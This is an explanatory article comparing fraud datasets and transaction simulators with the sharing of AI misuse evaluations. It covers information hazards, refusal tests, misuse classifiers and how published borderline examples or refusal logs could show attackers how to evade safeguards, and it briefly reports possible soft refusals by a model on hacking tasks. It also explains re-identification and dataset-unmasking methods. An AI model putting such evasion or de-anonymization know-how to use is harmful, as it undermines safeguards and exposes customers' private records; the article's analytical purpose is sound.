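# Fraud datasets and transaction simulators as a model for sharing AI misuse evaluations

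## Why fraud records and AI misuse tests are kept private

Fraud detection uses statistics and machine learning to find criminal activity in the records of banks, card issuers, insurers and telephone companies. Misuse evaluation is a younger field. Its researchers test whether an AI model can or will help someone cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and whether safeguards detect such requests. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

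Fraud researchers and AI evaluators both have trouble sharing their evidence. Comparing two fraud detectors requires running both on the same transactions, but banks seldom share their transaction records. Testing which of two AI models is more dangerous also requires giving both the same tasks, and the people who wrote the tasks may consider them unfit to publish. Fraud researchers use substitutes for real records, such as PaySim, a program that generates artificial mobile payments. How much AI evaluators can borrow from this approach depends on why each field keeps its material private.

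### Why banks withhold fraud data

One reason for secrecy is to prevent evasion. Bolton and Hand's review of the field, *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), argues that it makes no sense to describe detection techniques in detail in public, because doing so tells criminals what to avoid. Firms therefore withhold their data sets and often censor their results, so outsiders cannot judge the methods.

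Criminals do adapt to detection. From 1970 the United States required banks to report currency transactions above $10,000, and launderers responded by splitting larger sums into deposits below that line at several banks. Foster Provost described a case from telephone fraud in a comment printed with Bolton and Hand's review. Investigators had learned to spot "calling dens", places where fraudsters sold stolen wireless service, by their location, so the fraudsters moved the dens into vans and drove them round the city. But secrecy may keep information from academics more reliably than from criminals, because professional launderers often have contacts inside the banks who pass on details of the detection strategy.

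Fraud records are also kept private to protect the confidentiality of the innocent customers who appear in them. Bockel-Rickermann, Verdonck and Verbeke (2022), in *Fraud Analytics*, reviewed almost 300 papers from the previous decade and found that confidentiality and privacy requirements stop practitioners from sharing records. Researchers therefore rely on a few data sets, some outdated and some synthetic, and risk designing methods for a kind of fraud that has since changed or never looked like that. Protecting confidentiality is separate from preventing evasion, because a bank could delete every name from its files and still show a thief how its detector works.

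Firms also have commercial reasons to keep fraud records private. A bank can lose its customers' confidence by revealing that it is a major target for fraud, even if it caught most of the fraud, and card companies are often reluctant to release figures that might scare people out of using their cards. Firms can also skew the totals they do release to suit their interests. Bolton and Hand cite telephone operators who gave high estimates of their losses when they wanted tougher laws and low estimates when they wanted to reassure customers.

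### What a misuse evaluation contains

Misuse evaluations are hard to share mainly because people may learn from them how to cause the harm being tested, and rarely because they contain records of real people. The usual term for this risk is information hazard, which philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as the risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. His subtypes, which the forum post *Types of information hazards* sets out, are useful for analyzing a test. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to the most potent items among facts that are already public.

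The simplest evaluations are knowledge questions, often multiple-choice. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes testing Code World Model, a fairly small model for programming, on several sets of such questions before its release. Some sets were public, including WMDP, a collection of safer proxy questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Meta divided the private sets into tests of dual-use knowledge, which has both good and bad uses, and high-risk tests that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

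The answers to a knowledge test are obviously dangerous to publish, but the questions can be too, since a question may reveal which modification of which organism an expert thinks worth asking about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes an example with sensitive details removed from both. The question asks for a protocol to enhance some characteristic of a pathogen, with the characteristic and the pathogen blacked out. The cuts to the answer include four protocol steps of about 600 words. A reader can still see how much detail the task demands, but nothing that would help carry it out.

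In agent tasks, the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work. Meta's cybersecurity tests gave each model a command line, a Python shell and ten attempts at each challenge, with fifteen minutes per attempt. A model passed a challenge if any attempt succeeded. The model's output may be the most dangerous part of such a test, because a successful run on a real target produces a working exploit. A set of tasks can also carry a hazard that no single task has. The tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for agents, are meant to correspond to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. This makes the test more informative, but a full list of the tasks, in order, would outline the pathway. Under the same design principles, authors should also keep information hazards to a minimum.

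A refusal test checks whether a model declines requests that it should decline. Its prompts may be fairly tame, since a request can be dangerous without containing dangerous facts. The results are riskier to share because a log of the wordings that got an answer shows how to get around the safeguard. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) takes a cautious approach, publishing two paired example evaluations and restricting access to the full set of 107.

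A misuse classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that reads what users ask and what the model writes, and steps in when it detects something harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one that passes suspect biology requests to a less capable model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls tests of such systems safeguard evaluations in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. These tests need labelled examples of both harmful and harmless use, and the most revealing examples are the borderline ones. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Publishing the borderline examples would show them which disguises work, and fraud investigators have almost the same worry about evasion.

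When answers are open-ended, evaluators also write a grading guide, which can be more dangerous to release than any single answer because it may list every step a correct answer must contain and the mistakes that would spoil it. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, does not share solutions or scoring information for its private tests even with the companies whose models it assesses, partly to keep the results reliable. It reports only summary statistics so that developers cannot tune a model to particular tasks, and it uses a withheld set that no outside body sees to check whether scores on other tests are too good. Publishing a test can make its scores unreliable because, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, a model can appear more capable than it is when test items resemble its training data. There is also a commercial reason for secrecy,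 since some of the tests are proprietary.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Fraud detectors and misuse classifiers both sort a few bad cases from many good ones, and the same measures apply to both. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad.

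If 100 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, the base rate is 0.1%. A detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 99 of the frauds, but it would also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. Only 9% of its 1,098 alarms would be real. Bolton and Hand used the same rates to show that a bank must examine about a hundred flagged cases in detail to find nine frauds. Plain accuracy is misleading at such a low base rate, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues still found accuracy used in almost half of the papers they analysed, usually alongside other measures.

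Most detectors give each payment a suspicion score, and the bank sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest payments. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment, with ties counting as half. If two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest payments score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the fraud scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

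AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which matters a good deal for shared data. If a researcher tried the first detector on a convenient data set in which one payment in ten is fraudulent, its true and false positive rates and its AUC would stay the same, but 92% of its alarms would now be real. Anyone who saw only that data set would badly underestimate the work of running the detector in a bank.

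Misuse classifiers probably face even lower base rates. If one biology request in 100,000 were malicious (an invented figure), a classifier with the same two rates would raise about a thousand false alarms for each correct one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted the false alarms because it judged that a missed case could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, and in its own testing the diversions to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic describes the effect on missed harmful requests only qualitatively, saying that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. An outsider would need the labelled test set to measure how many it misses.

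### What secrecy costs and what release costs

Meta's report illustrates the first drawback of private tests. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public set, and anyone can check this because both the challenges and the model are available for download. It also solved 1 of 12 private challenges that required exploiting flaws in compiled programs. Nobody outside Meta can rerun those, or examine the failures to see whether the model couldn't do the task or was declining to. On the public set, Meta saw possible "soft refusals" from a rival model, which gave high-level advice but left the steps undone. According to McCaslin and colleagues, developers often publish results from privately developed tests with little documentation, and sometimes alter a public test substantially without clearly explaining the changes.

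Private tests also tend to be narrow. In 2024, Li and colleagues surveyed the practice and found that developers used manual, highly specific evaluations that covered only a few routes to harm. A low score on those routes does not show that a model is safe on others. Because the tests were private, outside researchers could not fill the gaps or use the tests to develop better safeguards.

When evidence is kept private, outsiders have to rely on its owner's account. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that a firm can mislead outsiders when it holds the evidence, though they prove nothing about AI developers. A milder example is *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic model.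 It agreed, on the public evidence, that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it objected that the finding may have rested on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of the unpublished evidence. Outsiders with more access can reach firmer conclusions. The evaluator METR saw non-public material behind a different Anthropic finding, on the risks of automated research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

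Publication would not solve all of these problems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* analyzed eight developers and found that the publicly described tests had rapidly saturated, meaning that models soon scored too high to be told apart. It also found that the tests' relevance to real risk was uncertain.

An owner who keeps a test private can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible because the copies cannot be recovered. Some leaks become less harmful over time because a bank can change its rules or a developer can repair a flaw. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a scheme for tiered release, would allow wider disclosure of a model's vulnerability after a repair or a set period such as twelve months. But no such repair exists for a method of making a pathogen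 more transmissible. The Forum's rule is therefore to share more widely only with high confidence that no hazard will follow.

Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They reason that the evaluator has already looked for the ability and not found it, and that outsiders need to be able to check such an important claim. This is a good argument for publishing the methods and results, but a much weaker one for publishing the test itself, because the test's answers are just as useful to a human attacker no matter which model failed it.

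## Publishing real fraud records with their features masked

A company that wants outsiders to test fraud detectors on its records can publish the real transactions and disguise what the columns describe. Each row is still a real payment, labeled as fraudulent or not, but a reader can't tell which number stands for the shop and which for the customer's age. Card-fraud researchers have relied for years on two datasets of this kind, and researchers of money laundering in Bitcoin rely on a third.

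### Principal components in the ULB-Worldline data

According to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a raw card record describes the payment, the cardholder and the merchant, and gives each cardholder and merchant a unique identifier. Investigators add the fraud label after consulting the cardholder. The ULB-Worldline dataset, from the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the payment company Worldline, covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. According to its description, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), the dataset keeps only the amount and the time in readable form. For confidentiality, 28 principal components, named V1 to V28, replace everything else.

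Principal component analysis turns a set of features into weighted sums of those features. It chooses the weights so that the first sum varies as much as possible from record to record, the second varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Suppose a company records only the amount of each payment and its distance from the cardholder's home, and measures both in standard deviations above the average. If the two have a positive correlation, the components are always:

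V1 = (amount + distance) / √2

V2 = (amount − distance) / √2

If amount and distance from home have a correlation of 0.6, V1 accounts for 80% of their variation. A payment whose amount is two standard deviations above average and whose distance is one above becomes V1 = 2.12 and V2 = 0.71. A reader who sees 2.12 in the first column can't tell whether the payment was large, far from home or a bit of both, and doesn't know that the column combines amount and distance. In the real dataset, each column may mix dozens of features.

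The calculation is easy to undo. Adding 2.12 and 0.71 and dividing by √2 gives back the amount, 2. The protection therefore comes from keeping the weights, the averages and the names of the original features secret. If the company keeps all the components, the distances between payments stay the same, so a detector can still learn where frauds cluster.

The file has no card identifier, not even a coded one, so a researcher can't follow a card from one payment to the next. Unless a masked column happens to summarize the card's recent use, the researcher would miss a thief who tests a stolen card with a small purchase before making a large one.

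### What counts as fraud in the IEEE-CIS data

The IEEE-CIS dataset comes from a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Vesta, a payments company, supplied 590,540 online card payments from a period of about six months, with 20,663 (3.5%) labelled as fraud. *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Fraud Detection using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) reports 431 features for each payment. Vesta masked the names of the identity features and of the extra features it engineered. Other columns remain readable, including the amount, the card brand and whether the card is credit or debit.

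*CardSim* (Allen, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board paper, describes the unusual rule behind the labels. Once someone reports fraud on an account, every later transaction there is labeled as fraud until the account closes or 120 days pass. Suppose a thief uses a card on Monday, the owner reports it on Tuesday, and the owner's usual music subscription goes through on Wednesday. That payment is labeled as fraud, although nothing about it is suspicious. A detector can get it right only by recognizing the account, so training on these labels rewards recognizing accounts as well as spotting signs of theft.

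Competitors noticed that if one of a client's payments is labelled as fraud, most of that client's other payments should be too, so working out which payments share a client improves the score. One entrant's blog post, *first tabular kaggle competition*, explains how to look for columns that together identify a client, starting with a card code, an address code and an email domain. This method is much less useful to a bank, which already knows which accounts its customers have reported and most needs to catch the first fraudulent payment.

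Researchers can limit the problem by keeping all of a card's payments in either the training data or the test data. *Posterior Regimes and Latent Deception* (2026) does this with the card code, which has 13,553 distinct values, but warns that the code is only a proxy for a customer. One value covers 14,932 payments in the training data of *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026), far more than one person is likely to make in a few months. A model that treats each code as one customer's history will sometimes combine the purchases of many people.

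### What masking costs researchers

Masking makes a detector's decisions hard to explain. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) applied SHAP, which divides a model's score among the features that produced it, to synthetic payments with readable columns. It used IEEE-CIS only to check another result, because learning that an anonymous column raised the score explains very little. Masking also removes some patterns. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* had to use a different dataset to look for groups of accounts sharing a device, because masking had left the IEEE-CIS device columns too sparse.

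Fairness is even harder to study. To check whether a detector wrongly blocks older customers more often, a researcher needs to know which customers are older. In the ULB-Worldline data, any information about age is spread across 28 columns. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues conclude in *Turning the Tables* (2022) that this makes fairness analysis impossible, which is one reason they released BAF, a suite of synthetic datasets with readable columns. Another bank also can't use a detector trained on V1 to V28, because it can't calculate those columns for its own payments without the secret weights.

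Allen describes the public datasets as dated, small and highly masked, but they remain popular. In February 2025, the ULB-Worldline dataset had the second most upvotes of 434,571 datasets on Kaggle. Even *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), a critique of research methods in card-fraud detection, uses it as its benchmark. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) tested language models on both the 2013 and the 2019 data, drawing 8,000 test payments from each at the original fraud rate. The 2013 sample contains about 14 frauds, so catching one more or one fewer changes recall by about seven percentage points.

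### Finding a person from a few purchases

Researchers accept these drawbacks partly to protect customers from re-identification, which means working out whose records they are without having the names. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, measured this risk in three months of card payments by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in one unnamed country. The data contained no names or account numbers, but a code linked each person's payments, and each payment had a date, a shop and a price.

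In the study's example, an attacker knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on September 23 and a certain restaurant on September 24. If only one person in the data did both, the attacker has found Scott's code and can read all his other purchases. The study generalizes this with a measure called unicity, which is the share of people who are the only match in the data for a given number of payments picked at random from their own record.

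Four payments, each known only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of people. Adding the approximate price raised the chance of singling someone out by 22% on average. Women were somewhat easier to single out than men (93% against 89%), as were people with high incomes compared with people with low incomes. When the researchers blurred the data by merging shops into groups of 350, dates into 15-day windows and prices into broad bands, four payments singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%.

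Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer's *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2015) objected that being unique in a dataset is different from being identified, because an attacker also needs an outside source that connects the purchases to a name. The 1.1 million customers were also probably only part of the country's population, so someone missing from the data might match the same purchases. The paper also called the blurring naive, because applying fixed bands to each column separately can leave only one person in a particular combination of bands.

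Sánchez and colleagues instead used k-anonymity, in which the publisher groups similar records and blurs them until each matches at least k − 1 others on every detail an attacker might know. The attacker then has at best a 1 in k chance of picking the right record. They tested the method on nearly four million Californian hospital records because De Montjoye and colleagues could not share the card data, for contractual and privacy reasons. The researchers first filled in plausible values for details that the state had suppressed. Almost 75% of the resulting records were unique to an attacker who knew everything the test allowed, but none were after k-anonymity was applied.

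The first objection is right, and the 90% figure is best read as the risk from an attacker who already knows four of a named person's purchases. But the hospital test is weak evidence about card data, because it had one row per admission and nothing linking a patient's visits. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016) made a similar point in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, writing that the hospital data "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets". Sánchez and colleagues considered it "very rash" to allow links between a person's records in a sensitive release, but fraud researchers often want them, because purchases on a stolen card stand out against the owner's usual spending. To make whole spending histories k-anonymous, a publisher would have to coarsen three months of shopping until several people's records looked identical, which would leave little useful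 detail.

The ULB-Worldline data contains little that this kind of attacker could use, since it has no readable shop column and nothing linking a card's payments. Someone who knew the exact amount and time of a friend's purchase might find its row, but would learn only 28 unreadable numbers and whether the payment was fraudulent. IEEE-CIS is more exposed because the identifier the competitors rebuilt, though it names nobody, restores some of the links between payments that the attack on Scott requires.

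### How outsiders unmasked the Elliptic dataset

Masking failed most clearly on data that was already public. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, released a dataset of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions with 166 features each, and 46,564 of the transactions are labelled as licit or illicit. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Bellei and Robinson (2019) presented it as the largest public set of labelled cryptocurrency transactions. Elliptic withheld the meaning of the features to protect its intellectual property, but every Bitcoin transaction also appears unmasked on a public ledger.

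Elliptic had masked each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This preserves the relative spacing of the values, which Alexander, a data scientist at the blockchain analysis firm Clain, used to infer the original scale of one column. Elliptic had also published the graph of payments between transactions, and the column tended to rise with the number of payments flowing into a transaction. Its sorted values differed by multiples of about 0.075. If the column counted a transaction's inputs, that gap represented one extra input, so the standard deviation was 1/0.075, or about 13.3. Every ordinary transaction has at least one input, so the lowest value represented one input, which put the average at about 2.6.

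Alexander recovered the number of outputs in the same way and searched the ledger for combinations that occurred only once. One transaction, for example, had a single input and 13,107 outputs. The 189 matches like this revealed the dates of the data and helped decode the fees and amounts. Alexander used these details to identify 92.9% of the transactions and the graph to identify another 6.6%.

Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, identified the remaining transactions. They also worked out the meaning of 91 of the 94 features describing a transaction and 60 of the 72 describing its neighbours. When they recalculated these features from the ledger, the results matched Elliptic's values exactly. They did not publish their list of transactions because Elliptic's licence forbids sharing modified versions of the dataset. However, Alexander's map was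 already on Kaggle.

Unmasking the data also exposed a serious flaw. Many features summarized the whole history of the Bitcoin addresses involved, up to a date after the end of the test period. A model classifying a transaction from 2016 could therefore use information about what the addresses in it did later, which no investigator could have known at the time. The same addresses appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could score well by memorizing them. Masking helped hide these errors from researchers using the data, though it didn't cause them. *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) added information about addresses to the dataset, but according to Šafář and colleagues, the masked columns already contained much of it.

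The extended version, Elliptic++, has a similar problem. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) used the public map to rebuild the dataset's address features with only the information available at the time of each prediction. The F1 of the best published type of model then fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and the model no longer beat a much simpler one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper behind the original dataset had 1,154 citations by October 2026, so the flaws may affect many other studies.

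### Which outside knowledge defeats masking

Masking works best against a reader who has only the published file. It hides the signals a company watches from fraudsters and competitors, and it hides most of what a row would reveal about a customer. It fails when the reader can get the same facts elsewhere. For Elliptic, there was a complete public copy of the transactions. In the shopping study, a few receipts would have been enough, because the shops and dates were readable and a code linked each person's payments.

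Someone who knew the original values for enough of the rows could undo masking by principal components. In the two-feature example, each masked column is a weighted sum of two features plus a constant, so it has three unknowns. Three payments with known values would normally be enough to find them and unmask every other row. A real dataset would take more rows, and the attacker would need to know every original feature, including any that the company calculated privately, which a former employee might manage but a stranger probably couldn't.

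Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) argue in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* that banks would need absolute guarantees of anonymity before publishing real data. Masking can't give such a guarantee, because its strength depends on what readers already know, and a publisher can't be sure what other records exist or which ones will leak later.

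## Simulating transactions from aggregate statistics

A bank can avoid the risk of unmasking by publishing no real transactions. A simulator is a program that produces artificial transactions from rules and statistics about how people, firms and criminals behave. Its author may need only totals and averages from the bank, and some simulators rely entirely on public statistics. The author also knows which transactions are criminal, because the program created them that way. It is much harder to know whether a detector that does well on simulated transactions would also do well in a bank.

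### How PaySim produces a month of payments

PaySim imitates a mobile money service, which lets customers hold and send money by phone. *Social Simulation of Commercial and Financial Behaviour for Fraud Detection Research* (Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson, 2014) described an early version that used no real transactions, because the service being studied was still in a trial phase. Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson knew the format of the service's database and guessed the rest. According to the original documentation, which voutilad's *A Fork of PaySim* reproduces, the project later gained access to the service's logs. This led to the version presented in *Paysim* (Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson, 2016).

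The researchers first reduced the company's logs, which covered one month of transactions in an African country, to aggregate statistics. An aggregate might be the number and average size of the transfers customers made in a given hour.

The program then creates clients, each of which acts for one imaginary customer. Clients make transactions as simulated time advances in one-hour steps. In the early version, a client could deposit money, withdraw it, transfer it or do nothing. The program chose among these at random, with odds that depended on the client's balance. A client with less than 15% of the maximum balance was more likely to make a deposit, while one with more than 80% was more likely to withdraw or transfer money.

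PaySim also simulates fraudsters. They take over customers' accounts, transfer the money to another account and then cash it out, according to *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection* (2024). PaySim generates these transactions itself, so it can label every one as fraud.

Baselight's *ealaxi paysim1* and FinClip's *用于欺诈检测的综合金融数据集* reproduce the description of the public dataset. A full run of 744 hours (31 days) produces about 24 million transactions, according to Baselight, and the public file is scaled down to a quarter, according to FinClip. It contains 6,362,620 transactions, of which 8,213 (0.13%) are fraudulent. In one row, a customer with a balance of 1,089.00 pays a merchant 1,060.31, leaving 28.69.

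The aggregates were too sensitive to publish, which made it difficult to release the program for others to run. *Bootstrapping the Paysim Financial Simulator for Open Source* (2017) solves this by calculating new parameters from PaySim's synthetic output. Anyone who runs the program with those parameters gets a simulation of a simulation, which may repeat any errors in the first one.

Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson built two other simulators with the same software toolkit. BankSim uses aggregated transactions that a Spanish bank released for a contest. RetSim simulates a chain of shoe shops and is based on several hundred million real records. The retailer knew of no fraud in those records, so the researchers invented dishonest staff who profit from fake refunds and discounts. This weakness is common in simulators, because designers often base honest customers on real statistics but make up the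 criminals' behavior themselves.

### Shortcuts in the PaySim file

A detector can find most of PaySim's frauds by checking whether the sender's balance fell by the amount of the payment. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found that it did, to within one unit of currency, in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of honest payments. In a real bank's records, the balance would normally fall by the right amount for honest payments too.

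Sharma measured the effect with average precision, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct as the detector's threshold falls. A perfect ranking scores 1. The detector scored 0.998 with the sender's balances and 0.768 without them.

*Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst, 2023) describes a related shortcut, which is to flag any payment equal to the sender's whole balance. This rule works so well that it raised suspicions that PaySim's developers had used it to generate the frauds. They denied this and said the bank had probably canceled transactions it recognized as fraud, which affected the recorded balances.

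*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* points out that PaySim's documentation warns that all four balance columns, two for the sender and two for the recipient, can reveal the fraud label. Sharma removed only the sender's columns because the recipient's did not seem to reveal the label in a comparable way. The score of 0.768 may therefore still partly reflect artifacts of the simulator.

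PaySim also has almost no customer histories. Visbeek and colleagues found that only 0.15% of sending accounts appear in more than one transaction, compared with 83% of receiving accounts. A detector therefore can't compare a payment with the customer's usual spending. Fraud occurs in only two of the five transaction types, transfers and cash withdrawals, but a real bank couldn't assume that the other three were free of fraud.

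### The laundering patterns in AMLSim and AMLworld

Money laundering is harder to simulate than the theft of one account because launderers move money through many accounts. They first bring criminal income into the financial system (placement), then move it around to hide its origin (layering), and finally spend or invest it (integration).

AMLSim, an IBM simulator, covers only layering. It creates a network of accounts and then generates payments between them in the style of PaySim, which lets each account make many payments (Sidiq and Wondaferew, 2024, *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning*). The network also includes eight typologies, which are general descriptions of how criminals carry out a type of crime. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) defines them as follows.

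| Pattern | How the money moves |
|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays several others |
| Fan-in | Several accounts pay one |
| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one, which then pays several others |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account |
| Simple cycle | Money passes through a chain of accounts and returns to the first |
| Random | Money passes through a chain of accounts and does not return |
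| Bipartite | One set of accounts pays a second set |
| Stack | One set of accounts pays a second set, which pays a third |

The launderer controls every account in a pattern, sometimes through shell companies.

Altman and colleagues' own simulator, AMLworld, also simulates the economy around the launderers. People earn salaries, companies buy supplies, and both may hold accounts at several banks and in several currencies. Some of these people and companies are criminal, with income from nine sources, including smuggling, extortion and embezzlement. They may launder this income through the eight patterns or spend it directly, for example on wages.

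AMLworld labels every payment of money that came from crime as laundering, however many times the money has changed hands. If A pays B $100 of criminal income, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, AMLworld labels all three payments as laundering. It traces the money even when criminals mix it with legitimate funds, which a real investigator could rarely do.

AMLworld also doesn't need real transactions as a starting point, or seed. It simulates each person's or company's behavior using statistical distributions, some of which come from public figures such as US tax data on salaries and pensions. If the output looks wrong, for example because people make too many payments per month, the researchers adjust the settings, but a small change to one setting sometimes shifts the overall laundering rate considerably.

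To check realism, Altman and colleagues compared one of their datasets with a study of 180 million transactions at an Italian bank. Gather-scatter and scatter-gather patterns accounted for about one transaction in 21,440 in the simulation and one in 21,000 at the bank. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the bank figure assumes that each of the 855 patterns found in the Italian study contained about ten transactions. The bank figure also includes only the patterns the researchers found, whereas the simulator's figure includes every one.

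### How well detectors do on AMLworld

Altman and colleagues published six AMLworld datasets, three with more laundering (HI) and three with less (LI). They trained detectors on the earliest 60% of each dataset's transactions and tested them on the last 20%. The table gives the best F1 score among detectors trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Days | Transactions | Laundering rate | Best F1 |
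|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Small | 10 | 5 million | 1 in 981 | 0.63 |
| HI-Medium | 16 | 32 million | 1 in 905 | 0.66 |
| HI-Large | 97 | 180 million | 1 in 807 | 0.49 |
| LI-Small | 10 | 7 million | 1 in 1,942 | 0.27 |
| LI-Medium | 16 | 31 million | 1 in 1,948 | 0.28 |
| LI-Large | 97 | 176 million | 1 in 1,750 | 0.24 |

The best detector was always a set of decision trees with extra columns describing the network around each payment, such as the number of cycles it belonged to. Graph neural networks, which learn from the network directly, came close on LI-Medium, but the researchers lacked the computing power to train them on the two largest datasets.

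The low scores on the LI datasets partly reflect how rare laundering is in them. Some laundering transactions may also be impossible to identify from the data a bank has. In LI-Large, only 19% of laundering transactions follow one of the eight patterns, and the rest look like ordinary business, such as payroll. When a smuggler pays an employee, AMLworld labels the payment as laundering because it tracks where the money came from, but a bank would see only a wage payment.

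Researchers can also use the simulator to measure how much banks would gain by sharing data, which no single bank could measure. Altman and colleagues compared detectors that each bank trained on its own transactions with detectors that the banks trained together. Sharing a detector generally improved the F1 scores, and sharing the whole network of transactions improved them much more. The Bank for International Settlements has also explored this kind of collaboration in Project Aurora (2023).

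### Fraud labels from Bayes' theorem in CardSim

CardSim, the Federal Reserve Board simulator that Allen published in 2025, generates ordinary card payments and then identifies the ones that look most like fraud, without simulating fraudsters.

Most of the simulator's settings come from public surveys. The number of payments a person makes each day and their typical size come from a national diary of consumer payments. Other Federal Reserve studies supply the shares of debit, credit, in-person and remote payments. Allen had to assume some of the rest, including how far from home people shop and thieves' preference for the late evening and early morning. In the published example, the program took about ten seconds to simulate a year of activity by 10,000 customers and 1,000 merchants, which came to 3.16 million payments.

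CardSim then calculates the odds that each payment is fraudulent from five features: card type, location type (in person or remote), amount, distance from home and time of day. It uses Bayes' theorem, which shows how to update a probability in light of new evidence. If F means fraud and x means the five features together, the formula is:

P(F | x) / P(not F | x) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

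The vertical bar means "given". Each R is a likelihood ratio, the probability of one feature among frauds divided by its probability among honest payments. A ratio above 1 makes fraud more likely.

CardSim assumes that 1% of payments are fraudulent. For a remote credit card payment made late at night, the odds of fraud before accounting for those features are therefore 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99. Credit cards account for 57% of frauds and 38% of all payments, so their share of honest payments is (0.38 − 0.57 × 0.01)/0.99, or 37.8%. The ratio of their share of frauds to their share of honest payments is 0.57/0.378, or 1.51. Remote payments make up 63% of frauds and 36% of all payments, which gives a ratio of 1.76 by the same method.

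Suppose the ratios for amount, distance and time are 3, 2 and 4 (invented figures). The five ratios multiply to about 64, so the odds become 64 to 99, a probability of 39%.

CardSim then ranks all the payments by their odds of fraud and labels the top 1% as fraud, rather than giving this payment a 39% chance of the label. If 100 real payments had these features, about 39 would be fraudulent, and no detector could tell them from the other 61 by these features alone. CardSim would normally give all 100 the same label, which makes fraud easier to learn. The ranking also exaggerates the patterns in the surveys. Credit cards account for 69% of the labelled frauds, rather than 57%, and remote payments for 75%, rather than 63%.

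Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the features are unrelated except through fraud, which Allen acknowledges is unrealistic. The survey shares for all payments are from 2022, but those for fraud come from a study of 2012 to 2016.

Allen trained three common types of detector on the example data. The best by F1 score caught 65% of the frauds, and 77% of its alarms were correct. But CardSim can't be used to test whether a detector catches a burst of spending on a stolen card, because a simulated fraud doesn't affect later payments. Allen presents CardSim as a complement to simulators that include fraud typologies.

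### Complete labels and circular tests

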